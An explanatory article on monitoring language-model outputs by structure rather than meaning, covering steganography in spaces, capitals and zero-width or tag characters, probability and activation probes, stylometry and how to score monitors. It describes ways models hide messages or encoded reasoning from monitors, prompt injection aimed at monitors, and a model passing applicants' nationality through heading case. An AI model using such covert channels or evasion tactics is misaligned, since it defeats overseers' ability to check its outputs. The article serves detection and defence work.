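# Monitoring AI model outputs by structure instead of meaning

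## Monitors that ignore meaning, and what they are meant to catch

Companies that run large language models commonly check what the models write, usually with a semantic monitor, which is another language model that reads an output and judges what it says. A structural monitor ignores the meaning of the output and uses only its form, its statistics or the internal state of the model that wrote it. It may count spaces, punctuation marks or small words such as "the" and "of", measure how predictable each word was, or look for patterns in the numbers that the model computed while writing. Both kinds can examine a final answer or a chain of thought, the text that a model writes while working towards an answer. Researchers use structural monitors because an output can contain things that its wording does not express, such as a hidden message, a calculation in private code, or signs that someone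 has changed the model.

### One answer, with its meaning removed in layers

*Learning Steganography Is Easy, Learning Steganographic Reasoning Is Hard* (Schulz, Fülle and Fruengel, 2026) illustrates ways of hiding data in text with a short answer to an arithmetic question. The answer begins "The train covers 120 km in 2 hours", works out an average speed of 60 km per hour and picks option B. A semantic monitor has no reason to flag this text, because it is a correct solution to a harmless problem.

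A monitor that ignores what words mean can still check formatting, such as sentence lengths, capital letters, digits and spaces, which can carry a hidden message. Schulz and colleagues encode the numbers 1, 0 and 2 in an answer without changing any words, by putting two spaces after the first word, one after the second and three after the third. They also tested whether GPT-5-mini, an OpenAI model, would notice tricks of this kind by having it rate answers from 1 (every part serves the task) to 10 (some part clearly does not). Answers that carried binary digits in single and double spaces averaged 1.5, the same as untouched answers, and so did answers that carried them in capital letters. A ten-line script that counts consecutive spaces would have found the answers with double spaces. The comparison is a little unfair to the language model, though, because its instructions told it to disregard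 typos, and a monitor with a description of the scheme could have decoded the digits.

A monitor can also ignore formatting. If it keeps only the function words, the small words that hold a sentence together, the opening becomes "the … … … … in … …". If it keeps only the parts of speech, the opening becomes determiner, noun, verb, number, noun, preposition, number, noun, a pattern that also fits "The bakery sold 40 loaves in 3 hours".

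How much information survives this stripping depends on what one is looking for. Stropkay, Chen and colleagues (2025) measured it for authorship in *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models*. They trained a separate small language model on the books of each of eight novelists, then checked which model best predicted a book that none of the models had seen. On intact text, the author's own model predicted best every time. The models still picked up reliable author-specific patterns for six of the eight novelists from content words alone, for five from function words alone, and for three from parts of speech alone. With only parts of speech, the average advantage of the author's own model across authors was no longer distinguishable from zero, so grammar by itself kept rather little information about authorship. The models had 643,041 tokens of training text per author, far more than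 a monitor gets from a single answer.

### Tokens, probabilities and activations

The remaining layers require some account of how a language model writes. It works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it computes a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and a function called softmax turns the scores into probabilities:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{l_i}}{\sum_j e^{l_j}}$$

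Here $l_i$ is the score of token $i$. Suppose that only three tokens could follow "The train covers 120", with scores of 2 for "km", 1 for "miles" and 0 for "people". Softmax gives them probabilities of 67%, 24% and 9%. The model then samples, which means it picks one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process. Sampling is why the same question can produce different answers. It also allows generated text to carry hidden information, because wherever several tokens would fit, the choice among them can encode part of a message.

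A monitor can discard each token and keep only its probability, which reduces the text to a list of numbers. *STEGOGUARD-LM* (Dimgba and Williams, 2026) describes a detector that mostly works this way. Two small language models, neither of which wrote the text, score every response. Fifteen of the detector's seventeen features come from these scores, including the average log probability, how much it varies, the share of unusually improbable tokens and the disagreement between the two models. The other two features are semantic, so the detector is a hybrid. A separate scanner looks for suspicious Unicode characters.

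A monitor can also read activations, the vectors of numbers that a model computes at each layer and each token on its way to the next set of scores. A probe is a small classifier or regression that researchers train to predict some property from these activations. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) compares monitors on one such property, whether a model relied on a hint in its prompt. A language model that judges the written reasoning can detect this reliance only if the text contains evidence of it, whereas a probe can use evidence that appears only in the activations.

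Calling a probe "structural" can be misleading, however, because activations represent meaning among other things, and a probe can recover it. The probes in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (2025), for example, take activations rather than text as input, but they detect conversations in which a lot is at stake, which depends on content.

### The prisoners' problem

Gustavus Simmons set out the standard model of hidden communication in 1984, and Yan, Chu and colleagues (2026) retell it in modern terms in *A Comprehensive Survey on Linguistic Steganography*. Alice and Bob are in prison and want to plan an escape. Eve, the warden, reads every message between them and will block the exchange and punish them if anything looks suspicious, so an openly encrypted letter would give them away. They need letters that look innocent but carry the plan. They share a secret key,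 which Alice uses to hide the plan in a letter and Bob uses to extract it.

In steganography, an ordinary letter is a cover text, a letter with a plan hidden in it is a stegotext, and the plan is the payload. Eve's job, called steganalysis, is to detect whether a letter contains a payload. She does not have to recover it, so a detector that ignores meaning could in principle do her job.

The warden's obvious method is to compare each letter with a reference distribution, the statistics of what prisoners normally write. Anwar, Piskorz and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Formalisation of Steganography With Applications to LLM Monitoring*, argue that this fails for a model's reasoning. To collect harmless reasoning traces, someone must already be able to tell which ones hide nothing, which is the original problem. Normal reasoning also differs considerably between models. The objection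 is weaker where an operator can deliberately produce clean text, as Dimgba and Williams did before hiding anything in it.

### Four things a monitor might look for

In steganographic messaging, as in Alice's case, the sender already has the information and only needs to conceal it. The train answer with 1, 0 and 2 in its spaces is an example, since the model is given the numbers and writes them into the text without calculating anything.

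In encoded reasoning, the model calculates in a form that others cannot read and does not try to make the text look innocent. Schulz and colleagues use a shell game with five cups, in which the model writes a code word for the ball's position after each move. A ball that passes through positions 1, 2, 3 and 4 produces the line "overshadow marinade vantage illusion". GPT-5-mini rated answers that opened with such words 9.9 out of 10 for suspiciousness on average, compared with 1.5 for answers with altered spaces. Semantic monitors may therefore be quite good at noticing encoded reasoning without being able to decode it. The code words imitate vocabulary that recurs in the chains of thought of o3, an OpenAI model. Anwar and colleagues consider it unclear whether o3's strange wording is a harmless habit or an attempt at encoding.

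Steganographic reasoning combines concealment with computation. Schulz and colleagues' example is a packing puzzle, in which the model tries one selection of items after another and reports the best. Whether a selection includes item A looks arbitrary, but it records the state of an unrelated calculation. If the hidden state runs 1, 1, 0, 1, item A is in, in, out, in, and the model uses that record to work out the next state. Models learn this far less readily than messaging or encoded reasoning, so a demonstration of either is little evidence about steganographic reasoning. Terminology varies, and a result published under one name may concern another kind of reasoning. Anwar and colleagues, for instance, use "steganographic" and "encoded" reasoning interchangeably.

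A behaviour shift is a change in how a model responds, with no secret involved. It can come from fine-tuning (further training on new examples), a replacement model or instructions that someone has slipped into the model's input. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* describes an accidental shift. From GPT-5.1 onwards, the company's models mentioned goblins, gremlins and similar creatures more and more often because a training reward favoured creature metaphors. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, mentions of "goblin" rose by 175% after the launch of GPT-5.1. One optional personality, "Nerdy", accounted for 2.5% of responses but 66.7% of the mentions.

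The change showed only in word counts over many answers, not in any single answer that mentioned a goblin. A monitor for such a case has to compare two sets of text. A detector of hidden messages usually has to judge one output at a time, so success at one task does not establish success at the other.

### Why discard meaning, and what it costs

A monitor that reads a text can be influenced by it. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a language model has no built-in boundary between instructions and data, because it only predicts the next token from all the text so far. In his example, a job applicant hides an instruction to approve the application inside a CV, and the recruiter's screening model follows it. An output under review could contain similar instructions for its monitor.

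Text can persuade a monitor without giving it an explicit order. In *The Ends Justify the Thoughts*, Howe and Carroll (2025) trained a small model, Llama 3 8B, towards behaviour such as complying with harmful requests, then gave it written principles that forbade the behaviour. It broke the principles increasingly often and wrote justifications for doing so. When the original Llama was used as the monitor, in a growing number of cases it flagged a violation if it had only the answer but approved the same answer if it also had the reasoning. A more capable monitor, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, made this mistake in at most two of about 60 cases, so the weakness is largely limited to small monitors, but those are the ones that companies can afford to run on everything. In *Reasoning or Rambling?*, Zhao, Li and colleagues (2025) found that meaningless padding or a repeated conclusion could sway language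 models as much as coherent reasoning did, or more.

No argument can change a count of double spaces, but a sender who can control the form of a text can try to keep its statistics normal. Dimgba and Williams cite work in which adaptive methods evaded probes on activations. Monitors that ignore meaning can also miss an answer that openly explains, in ordinary prose, how to do something dangerous, because its form is ordinary.

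Structural features may transfer across topics because every text has function words, punctuation and grammar, whatever it is about. Stropkay and colleagues found some support for this when models they trained on two authors' books about the land of Oz still matched each author to a book set elsewhere. *Consistent yet Contextual* (2026), a study of authorship across online communities, reports more mixed results. Its style model keeps a substantial signal in communities absent from training, but it is less accurate there and may have learned some topic along with the style.

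That confusion may be unavoidable. Miralles-González, Huertas-Tato and colleagues (2025), in *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification*, review earlier work in which many features that should have been independent of topic turned out to correlate with it. A recipe has more numbers and commands than a condolence letter, so a monitor trained on letters as examples of normal text may flag the recipe. Because form and content are never fully separable, a monitor meant to ignore content needs to be tested on subjects outside its training data.

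The most practical argument for these monitors is that many need little computation. Counting characters takes almost none, and probes add little because they reuse activations the model already computes in order to write, as *GateWatch* (2026) explains. *GateWatch* also tests a thousand of its probes running alongside one model. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) likewise contrasts reusing internal features with the computation needed to pass the full output through a second language model. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, probes matched or beat small language-model monitors with orders of magnitude less computation. In the same experiments, using probes to filter most of the traffic and a language model to examine what they passed on consistently outperformed using probes alone. Not every structural monitor saves computation. Token-probability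 features such as Dimgba and Williams's require two additional models to process each response. Probes also require access to the model's internals, which an outside customer rarely has.

A structural monitor might also protect privacy, because nobody has to read the conversation, but structure alone can reveal its topic. Chat services often send an answer in pieces as the model writes it, and encryption hides the words but not the size and timing of the pieces. In *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) trained classifiers on size and timing alone to pick out questions about the legality of money laundering from more than 11,000 unrelated questions. For 17 of 28 models, the classifiers scored above 98% on a measure of precision and recall. The test covered only one topic, and the classifiers had trained on other phrasings of the same question, but operators who store structural features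 should probably treat them as private data too.

### Scoring a monitor

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the detection threshold above which an output counts as suspicious. Take ten outputs, five with hidden messages and five clean. A monitor gives the first five scores of 90, 80, 60, 50 and 30, and the clean ones 70, 40, 20, 15 and 10. The threshold determines both what it catches and what it flags by mistake:

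| Threshold | Hidden messages caught | Clean outputs flagged (false-positive rate) |
|---|---|---|
| 75 | 2 of 5 (40%) | 0 of 5 (0%) |
| 55 | 3 of 5 (60%) | 1 of 5 (20%) |
| 25 | 5 of 5 (100%) | 2 of 5 (40%) |

AUROC summarises the ranking without requiring a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen bad output scores above a randomly chosen clean one. Here, the bad outputs at 90 and 80 score above all five clean ones, those at 60 and 50 score above four each, and the one at 30 scores above three. The bad output therefore scores higher in 21 of the 25 possible pairs, which gives an AUROC of 0.84. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1.

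This monitor has an AUROC of 0.84, but at the only threshold in the table without false alarms, it misses three hidden messages out of five. A report on a monitor therefore needs to give the threshold and the false-positive rate along with the AUROC. Dimgba and Williams stress this because an alarm in their system triggers an automatic rewrite, and at a more sensitive setting the system altered 35 of 104 clean responses. The number of clean outputs in a test also matters. If a monitor is tested on only five and flags none, its true false-positive rate could still be as high as 45%, at the usual 95% confidence level. How much a given rate matters in practice depends on how rare hidden messages are.

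## Formatting and invisible characters

Much of a text's formatting can change without affecting its meaning. A writer can put one space or two after a full stop, capitalise a heading as "Travel time" or "Travel Time", or begin list items with dashes or asterisks. If a sender and a receiver agree that one option means 0 and the other means 1, each choice can carry one bit of a message. *A Survey on Semantic Steganography Systems* (Figueira, 2021) calls this format-based steganography. It is usually a form of steganographic messaging, although researchers have also used formatting schemes to test steganographic reasoning.

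Some carriers are invisible. Computers store each character as a numerical code assigned by the Unicode standard, and some of these characters don't show on the screen. *Unveiling Unicode's Unseen Underpinnings in Undermining Authorship Attribution* (2025) describes a scheme in which the zero-width space stands for 0 and the zero-width non-joiner stands for 1. Two of these characters inside the word "train" would add two bits without changing how the word looks. Other schemes replace a letter with a look-alike from another alphabet. For example, the Latin letter "a" has code 97 and its Cyrillic look-alike has code 1072, but most fonts draw them identically.

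### Why a semantic monitor may approve the text

A semantic monitor usually has to judge whether an output is harmful, dishonest or off-task, and formatting doesn't affect any of these. For example, adding an extra space to "The train covers 120 km" doesn't make it harmful. The monitor normally receives the extra characters, unless an earlier step removes them, but its task gives it no reason to flag them. This may be why, in tests by Schulz and colleagues, GPT-5-mini judged answers with altered spaces no more suspicious than unaltered ones.

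Monitors can do much better when they are asked directly whether a text contains a watermark. Hellmeier (2025), in *Security and Detectability Analysis of Unicode Text Watermarking Methods*, hid the words "Secret Message" in a dummy text with ten different methods, then asked six language models whether each version contained a watermark. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro were right about all ten and about the unmarked original. Claude Sonnet 4 missed one, while Teuken 7B, a much smaller model, recognised only one. Each model was given each text once, and there was only one clean text, so the results are compatible with almost any false-positive rate. No model could extract the full message when told only the name of the method. With the method's source code, GPT-5 extracted it in five of ten cases. GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro are now more than a year old, and newer models are probably better at this.

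Invisible characters can also influence a monitor. Unicode has a deprecated block of "tag" characters that duplicate the ordinary keyboard characters. Almost no font displays them, so a person checking an output usually wouldn't see them. According to *On Seeding Watermarks to Detect Verbatim LLM Copy-Paste Responses* (2026), several leading models have read these characters as ordinary text and followed instructions written in them.

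### How much formatting can carry

A sender who can freely make *n* two-way choices can form 2ⁿ patterns, which carry at most *n* bits. For example, an answer with 200 gaps between words can carry 200 bits, or 25 eight-bit characters, if each gap can be either a single or a double space. A choice among *k* options carries at most log₂ *k* bits. If the order of a five-item list does not matter, the sender can choose any of 120 orders, which can carry about 6.9 bits.

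A sender can insert as many zero-width characters as they like, so there is no fixed limit on how much data these characters can hide. One tool, StegCloak, uses six different ones, according to *Safeguarding LLMs Against Misuse and AI-Driven Malware Using Steganographic Canaries* (Raz, Putrevu and colleagues, 2026). Each character could therefore carry up to 2.6 bits. Raz and colleagues describe the capacity of whitespace and zero-width methods as high, whereas Yan and colleagues describe methods that modify an existing text as low in capacity and vulnerable to statistical detection. They differ partly because Yan and colleagues are comparing these methods with newer ones that generate the whole text around the message. Whether the capacity is high or low also depends on how conspicuous the sender is willing to be.

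A hidden channel can do harm even if it carries only one bit per output. Anwar and colleagues trained a model to summarise loan applications and, in separate runs, to accept or reject applicants using only the summaries. The summaries did not state nationality, but their headings were in capitals for English applicants and in lower case for Welsh applicants. The model accepted every English applicant and rejected every Welsh one. A semantic monitor checking the summaries for mentions of nationality would have found none.

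### Scanning for characters that do not belong

The simplest detector compares each character's code in the raw output with a list. It can flag zero-width characters, tag characters, unusual kinds of space, and control characters that reverse the direction of text. It can also find look-alikes by searching for words that mix alphabets, such as an English word with one Cyrillic letter. The scanner has to run before anything displays or cleans the text. It needs no statistics for the characters on its list, since a single unexpected one is enough. Dimgba and Williams's detector includes such a scanner.

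A scanner that looks for unexpected characters needs different rules for different languages and uses. *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress* (Metere, 2026) treats zero-width spaces, tag characters and direction overrides as having no legitimate use in the messages of AI agents. That is reasonable for plain English, but a broader list would flag legitimate text elsewhere. Ordinary Persian spelling uses the zero-width non-joiner, many family emoji contain a zero-width joiner, and the emoji flags of England, Scotland and Wales contain tag characters.

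An alarm also does not show who inserted the character. Raz and colleagues add hidden marks to confidential documents so that an AI service can recognise and block the documents when someone uploads them. A model that quotes from a marked document might reproduce the mark without trying to hide anything.

### Counting formatting choices

Scanning character codes won't reveal a message hidden in capital letters, bullet points or ordinary spaces, because normal text contains them too. To find one, a monitor has to compare how often and in what order the model uses these characters with the model's usual output.

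Suppose that a model normally puts the opening words of 20% of its list items in bold. A suspect answer has 40 list items, and 18 of them open in bold. The expected number is 40 × 0.2 = 8, and the standard deviation is

$$\sqrt{40 \times 0.2 \times 0.8} \approx 2.5$$

so 18 is about four standard deviations too many. If each item were an independent choice, a clean answer would have 18 or more bold openings about once in 3,300 times. A hidden message could easily cause such an excess, because encrypted data looks like a series of coin tosses and would put about half of the items in bold.

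This calculation's weak point is that it assumes the items are formatted independently. Suppose that the 40 items form eight lists of five, and that the model formats each list uniformly, with bold openings in 20% of lists. The model then makes only eight independent choices. About 6% of clean answers would have at least four bold lists, and so at least 20 bold items, but the item-by-item calculation would give a probability of one in 46,000. A monitor that used this calculation would raise many false alarms, even though its threshold would appear extremely strict.

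In clean text, this model formats every item in a list the same way, so the order of bold and plain items can also reveal a hidden message. Eight lists of five contain 32 pairs of neighbouring items. Clean text has no formatting changes within these pairs, whereas a random message encoded item by item would have about 16. A monitor that counts these changes can detect the message even if the total number of bold items is normal.

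A sender who knows the model's habits can imitate them, but doing so reduces capacity. A two-way choice that must come out one way with probability *p* carries at most

$$H(p) = -p\log_2 p - (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. For *p* = 0.2 this is 0.72 bits, so eight uniform lists could carry at most 5.8 bits instead of the 40 available in unrestricted items. Over many answers, however, even this could add up to a substantial message.

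Counting within one answer helps little with the loan summaries, because the model chooses a heading style only once per document. If it normally uses both styles, neither looks odd. The pattern appears only if the operator thinks to compare summaries by nationality. With ten applicants from each of two countries and ten summaries in each style, the styles would split perfectly by country by chance about once in 92,000 times.

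### Do models have stable formatting habits?

These tests depend on the model having habits. *Idiosyncrasies in Large Language Models* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2025) provides good evidence that models have them. The researchers gave the same prompts to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Grok-2, Gemini 1.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V3, and trained a classifier on 10,000 responses from each to tell which model had written a text. On 1,000 further responses per model, the classifier was right 97.1% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

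To isolate formatting, Sun and colleagues replaced the text with "xxx" and kept only markdown, the symbols that mark headings, bold and italic text, lists and code blocks. A classifier trained on the result identified the right model 73.1% of the time. For four smaller models trained to follow instructions, the figure was 77.7%, against 25% for guessing. It fell to 38.5% for the base versions of those models, which had not had this training and mostly wrote plain text. Word choice distinguishes models even better than markdown does. Without any special characters, accuracy for the five chat models was 95.1%, and shuffling the remaining words reduced it only to 88.9%.

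The results show that different models format text differently. Showing that one answer from a known model contains a message is harder. The results also suggest that a baseline could tolerate some changes in settings. When Sun and colleagues varied how randomly Llama 3.1 8B chose its tokens, a classifier identified which of five settings had produced a text only 37.9% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

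A new version of the model or a different request can matter much more. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted formatting in essays by twelve models, usually ten essays per model for each type of request. The counts below are per 1,000 words, first with no instruction about format and then with instructions to write flowing prose without markdown.

| Model | Markdown features, no instruction | Markdown features, prose only | Em dashes, no instruction | Em dashes, prose only |
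|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 6.27 | 0 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 1.43 | 0.29 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.96 | 0 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An operator who kept a baseline from GPT-4.1 after switching to GPT-5.4 would find nearly every essay abnormal. One sentence from a user also removed almost all of Claude Opus 4.6's em dashes. A baseline therefore has to match the model version and the kind of request. It also needs more than ten essays. In a second experiment with the same basic request, GPT-4.1 produced a similar 11.51 em dashes per 1,000 words, but GPT-5.4 produced 0.75, about half its rate in the first experiment.

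### Removing the carrier without detecting it

An operator can avoid needing a baseline by normalising every output, or rewriting it in a standard form. If a program reduces every run of spaces to one, it removes any message encoded in double spaces, whether or not anyone suspected it was there. Figueira points out that messaging services sometimes do this by accident when they correct apparent formatting errors.

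Metere tested normalisation with working encoders and decoders, using the mutual information between the hidden bits *X* and the bits *Y* that the receiver recovered:

$$I(X;Y)=H(X)-H(X\mid Y)$$

Here $H(X)$ is the uncertainty about a hidden bit before the receiver decodes the text, and $H(X\mid Y)$ is the average uncertainty that remains. For random bits, the difference is 1 if the receiver gets every bit right and 0 if the recovered bits are unrelated to the hidden ones. A receiver who is right three times out of four, with errors equally likely in both directions, gets 0.19 bits of information per bit sent. In Metere's system, stripping invisible characters, replacing look-alikes and sorting the fields of structured data into a fixed order brought the measure to zero for those carriers. Messages encoded in the number of spaces or punctuation marks survived intact at the default settings,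 which only logged them, but disappeared when the system was set to rewrite the text. The system also flagged every message in these two carriers, but every message in the benchmark contained a secret, so the benchmark doesn't measure false alarms.

The default settings were cautious because formatting sometimes matters. Metere gives long code blocks and deliberately formatted tables as examples of text that aggressive filtering could damage. In Python, the spaces at the start of a line determine which instructions belong together, so collapsing them can break a program or change what it does. Collapsing spaces also makes space-aligned columns unreadable, and removing the line breaks from a poem changes the poem. Even standard character clean-up can alter meaning. NFKC, a common form of Unicode normalisation, turns the superscript in 2⁵ into an ordinary digit, so 2⁵ (32) becomes 25. An operator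 can exempt code, tables and verse, but a sender can then hide messages in the exempted text.

Normalisation also destroys evidence. Unless the operator keeps the original text or scans it before normalising, nobody will learn that a model was trying to send hidden messages.

Having another language model paraphrase the output worked poorly in the loan experiment. Anwar and colleagues found that after a mild paraphrase, the decisions still matched nationality 100% of the time when headings carried the signal, and 96% when the choice between numbered and bulleted lists carried it. A more aggressive paraphrase reduced these figures to 61% and 74%. Since the financial details alone would support about 70% accuracy, little of the list signal may have remained. But the aggressive paraphrase also damaged the content of 12% of the sampled summaries for each signal, according to a language model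 that compared them with the originals. In one example from the wider experiment, annual expenses of $18,742 became monthly expenses of $18,742. A short script that put every heading in the same case would have removed the heading signal completely without changing the financial figures, but only if someone had thought to standardise headings.

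## Writing style: function words, grammar and vocabulary

Writers differ in how often they use small words, how long their sentences run and how varied their vocabulary is, and some of these habits persist when the subject changes. Stylometry, the measurement of writing style, is much older than language models. Its best-known early result concerns the Federalist Papers, 85 essays that Alexander Hamilton, James Madison and John Jay published under one pseudonym in 1787 and 1788. Historians could not settle whether Hamilton or Madison wrote twelve of them. In 1963 the statisticians Frederick Mosteller and David Wallace counted common words in the undisputed essays. Hamilton used "upon" about three times per thousand words and Madison hardly ever. In the twelve disputed essays, "upon" and other small words appeared at rates much closer to Madison's, so Mosteller and Wallace attributed all twelve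 to him.

Counting the word "constitution" would have helped little, because both men were writing about the constitution. *Detecting Authorship in Political Texts with Inductive Stylometry* (2026) explains that researchers studying a text's topic commonly delete its most frequent words or give them less weight. Researchers studying style keep these words because they reflect how a writer habitually builds sentences and joins clauses. A structural monitor can use the same words to compare a suspect output with a model's normal writing.

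### Burrows' Delta

In 2002 the literary scholar John Burrows proposed a measure of stylistic distance called Delta, which researchers still use. It starts from a list of the most frequent words in a collection of texts. Burrows used 150 words, according to *The Life of Lazarillo de Tormes and of His Machine Learning Adversities* (2016), while *Is Luke the Author of a Gospel and the Acts* (2026) gives 50 to 500 as the usual range. Pronin and Kazartsev (2026), in *Rank-Turbulence Delta and Interpretable Approaches to Stylometric Delta Metrics*, set out the calculation. It first standardises the frequency $p_i$ of each word $i$:

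$$z_i = \frac{p_i - \mu_i}{\sigma_i}$$

Here $\mu_i$ is the word's mean frequency across the collection and $\sigma_i$ is its standard deviation. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the values of $z_i$ in texts $A$ and $B$, Delta is the mean absolute difference between them over the $n$ words on the list:

$$\Delta(A,B) = \frac{|a_1-b_1| + |a_2-b_2| + \dots + |a_n-b_n|}{n}$$

A lower Delta means a more similar style. Suppose either Ann or Ben wrote a disputed text, and the list has only three words. The table gives invented frequencies per 1,000 words, with standardised values in brackets.

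| Word | Mean | Standard deviation | Disputed text | Ann | Ben |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| the | 65 | 10 | 60 (−0.5) | 62 (−0.3) | 70 (+0.5) |
| and | 30 | 5 | 30 (0.0) | 29 (−0.2) | 34 (+0.8) |
| upon | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 (−1.0) | 3.0 (+1.5) | 0.7 (−0.8) |

The standardised differences between the disputed text and Ann's writing are 0.2, 0.2 and 2.5, so her Delta is 2.9 ÷ 3 = 0.97. For Ben they are 1.0, 0.8 and 0.2, so his Delta is 2.0 ÷ 3 = 0.67, and he is the likelier author. Ann would have been the closer match on raw frequencies, which differ from those of the disputed text by a total of 5.5 per thousand words for her and 14.2 for Ben. Standardising changes the answer because the use of "upon" varies little across the collection, so a difference of 2.5 per thousand is unusually large for "upon", though it would mean almost nothing for "the".

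"Upon" accounts for 2.5 of the 2.9 points that separate Ann from the disputed text. Pronin and Kazartsev use this kind of breakdown to show which words produce a distance, and an operator could use it to see which words set off an alarm. If most of the distance comes from "she" and "her", the output may simply be about a woman. *Did Mary Shelley Write Frankenstein?* (2026) avoids this problem by removing pronouns from the list, along with words that appear in too few of the texts. Long lists also make the distance depend partly on the subject. The *Lazarillo* study used the 2,500 most frequent words for one variant of Delta, and a list of that length is bound to include many ordinary nouns and verbs.

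Delta has two limits. It always ranks one candidate closest, even if neither Ann nor Ben wrote the text, so a monitor needs a threshold for "too far from everyone". Delta also needs a lot of text. At 60 uses per thousand words, a 200-word answer contains "the" 12 times on average. If each word is an independent draw, the standard deviation of that count is about 3.4, or 17 per thousand words, which is more than the spread between writers in the table. In 10,000 words, it falls to about 2.4 per thousand. Delta is therefore much better suited to comparing large batches of outputs than to judging one short answer.

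### Removing the subject from a text

Choosing small words for the list is one way to ignore content. Another is to alter the text itself before measuring it. Keeping only function words or parts of speech, as in the earlier train example, discards a lot of information. In 2017 Efstathios Stamatatos proposed a compromise called text distortion, which keeps the most common words of the language and masks the rest. In one version, each letter of a masked word becomes an asterisk and each digit becomes a hash sign. If only "the" and "in" are common enough to keep, "The train covers 120 km in 2 hours" turns into:

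`The ***** ****** ### ** in # *****`

Masking hides topic words such as "train" but keeps word lengths, punctuation and the positions of common words. Stamatatos found that it improved existing attribution methods, especially when the disputed texts covered different topics from the training texts. Choosing how many common words to keep takes judgement, because a long list may include topic words such as "train", while a very short one preserves little of the style.

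Stropkay and colleagues trained small language models on eight novelists, and their results show roughly how much harder each kind of stripping makes it to tell the novelists apart. Unlike Delta, these models can learn from word order as well as word frequency. Content words alone and function words alone each separated the novelists significantly less well than the full text did, and the difference between the two was not statistically significant. Parts of speech did worst. Stropkay and colleagues describe this version as significantly worse than function words alone, but the p-value of 0.06 is just above the usual threshold of 0.05.

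Content words may identify an author by subject matter rather than style. A model trained on Herman Melville may recognise another of his books partly because it has sailors in it. Stropkay and colleagues could check for this with the Oz books, because L. Frank Baum and his successor, Ruth Plumly Thompson, wrote about the same invented country. The publisher credited the fifteenth book to Baum, but scholars now attribute it to Thompson, and the model trained on her Oz books predicted it better than the model trained on his. The test used intact text, so it does not show that function words or grammar alone would have been enough.

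### The footprint of generated text

The same measurements can separate human writing from text generated by a language model. Shan, Lee and Hao (2026), in *AI Writers Have a Consistent Stylometric Footprint, but AI Editors Do Not*, tested this on about 5,000 human texts and 40,000 texts generated by eight models with freely downloadable weights. The texts were Wikipedia articles, WikiHow guides, scientific abstracts, Reddit answers and Reddit stories.

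For each text, a program calculated 14 features:

- the number of words, the number of sentences and the average sentence length
- the shares of long words, content words, vowels, consonants and punctuation
- the depth of the most deeply nested grammatical structure
- two readability scores
- lexical diversity, entropy and burstiness, which all describe how a text repeats its words

Lexical diversity is the number of different words divided by the total number of words. In "the train passed the station" it is 4 ÷ 5 = 0.8. Entropy measures how evenly a text spreads its use across those words:

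$$H = -\sum_w p(w)\log_2 p(w)$$

Here $p(w)$ is the share of the text that consists of word $w$. "The" makes up 40% of the example and each other word 20%, so the entropy is 1.92 bits. If all five words were different, it would be 2.32 bits. Calculating this entropy requires only the text, whereas calculating the entropy of a model's next-token probabilities requires access to a model. Burstiness is the standard deviation of the word counts divided by their mean, so it is high when a few words are much more frequent than the rest.

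Shan and colleagues fed the features to a logistic regression, a simple classifier that adds them up with learned weights and converts the total into a probability. It classified 91.74% of texts correctly on a set with equal numbers of human and generated texts, where guessing would score 50%. Accuracy within single domains ranged from 92.57% for scientific abstracts to 95.83% for stories. It varied more between individual models. The model sizes below are in billions of parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model.

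| Model family | Accuracy on the smaller model | Accuracy on the larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 | 99.09% (7B) | 92.47% (72B) |
| Llama 3 | 97.78% (8B) | 95.38% (70B) |
| Gemma 3 | 98.15% (12B) | 98.11% (27B) |
| GPT-OSS | 98.77% (20B) | 79.45% (120B) |

The larger model was harder to distinguish from people in every family, although the difference for Gemma is negligible. Four pairs are too few to establish a trend, but all eight models are well behind today's best, so the high accuracy may not carry over to the best ones. Accuracy was also lower on two somewhat newer commercial models, at 82.1% for Gemini 3 Flash and 78.6% for GPT-5.4-mini. It is hard to say how much of that drop comes from the models themselves, because accuracy on Llama 8B was also lower in a side experiment with fewer texts, at 80.7% compared with 97.78% in the main experiment at the same settings.

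The most consistent parts of the footprint were high lexical diversity, about two standard deviations above the human average, and high entropy, about one above. Lexical diversity was among the five most useful features in 13 of 14 test conditions, and entropy in 12. Both measures vary with text length, because a longer text repeats more words but also has room for more different ones. Shan and colleagues therefore removed the two features that record length directly, and accuracy fell only to 90.98%. Accuracy also stayed above 90% in each of four length bands. GPT-OSS 120B was again the exception, because lexical diversity contributed almost nothing to detecting it and burstiness was the most useful feature.

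Accuracy on an evenly mixed test set is a poor measure of false alarms. The classifier caught 91.3% of generated texts when Shan and colleagues set the threshold to flag 5% of human texts, and 80.1% when they set it to flag 1%.

A classifier like this is of limited use to an operator who already knows that a model wrote the output, since every clean output has the footprint too. It could help check whether an AI agent that should write its own reports is copying passages from human sources, or whether a person who should review the agent's work is handing the job to another model.

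### Why edited text looks different

People also use language models to edit their own writing, and the edited text might show the same stylistic patterns more weakly. To test this, Shan and colleagues had three of the models edit 1,000 human texts according to 31 instructions, such as "Paraphrase this", and analysed 273,420 edited versions.

The 14 features separated edited text very well from fully generated text (AUROC 0.98) but less well from untouched human text (AUROC 0.80). At a false-positive rate of 5%, the classifier caught only 33.8% of edited texts. When choosing among all three categories, it classified 31.9% of edited texts as human and 5.5% as generated. On these measures, an edited text stays closer to its human original than to a text that a model wrote from scratch.

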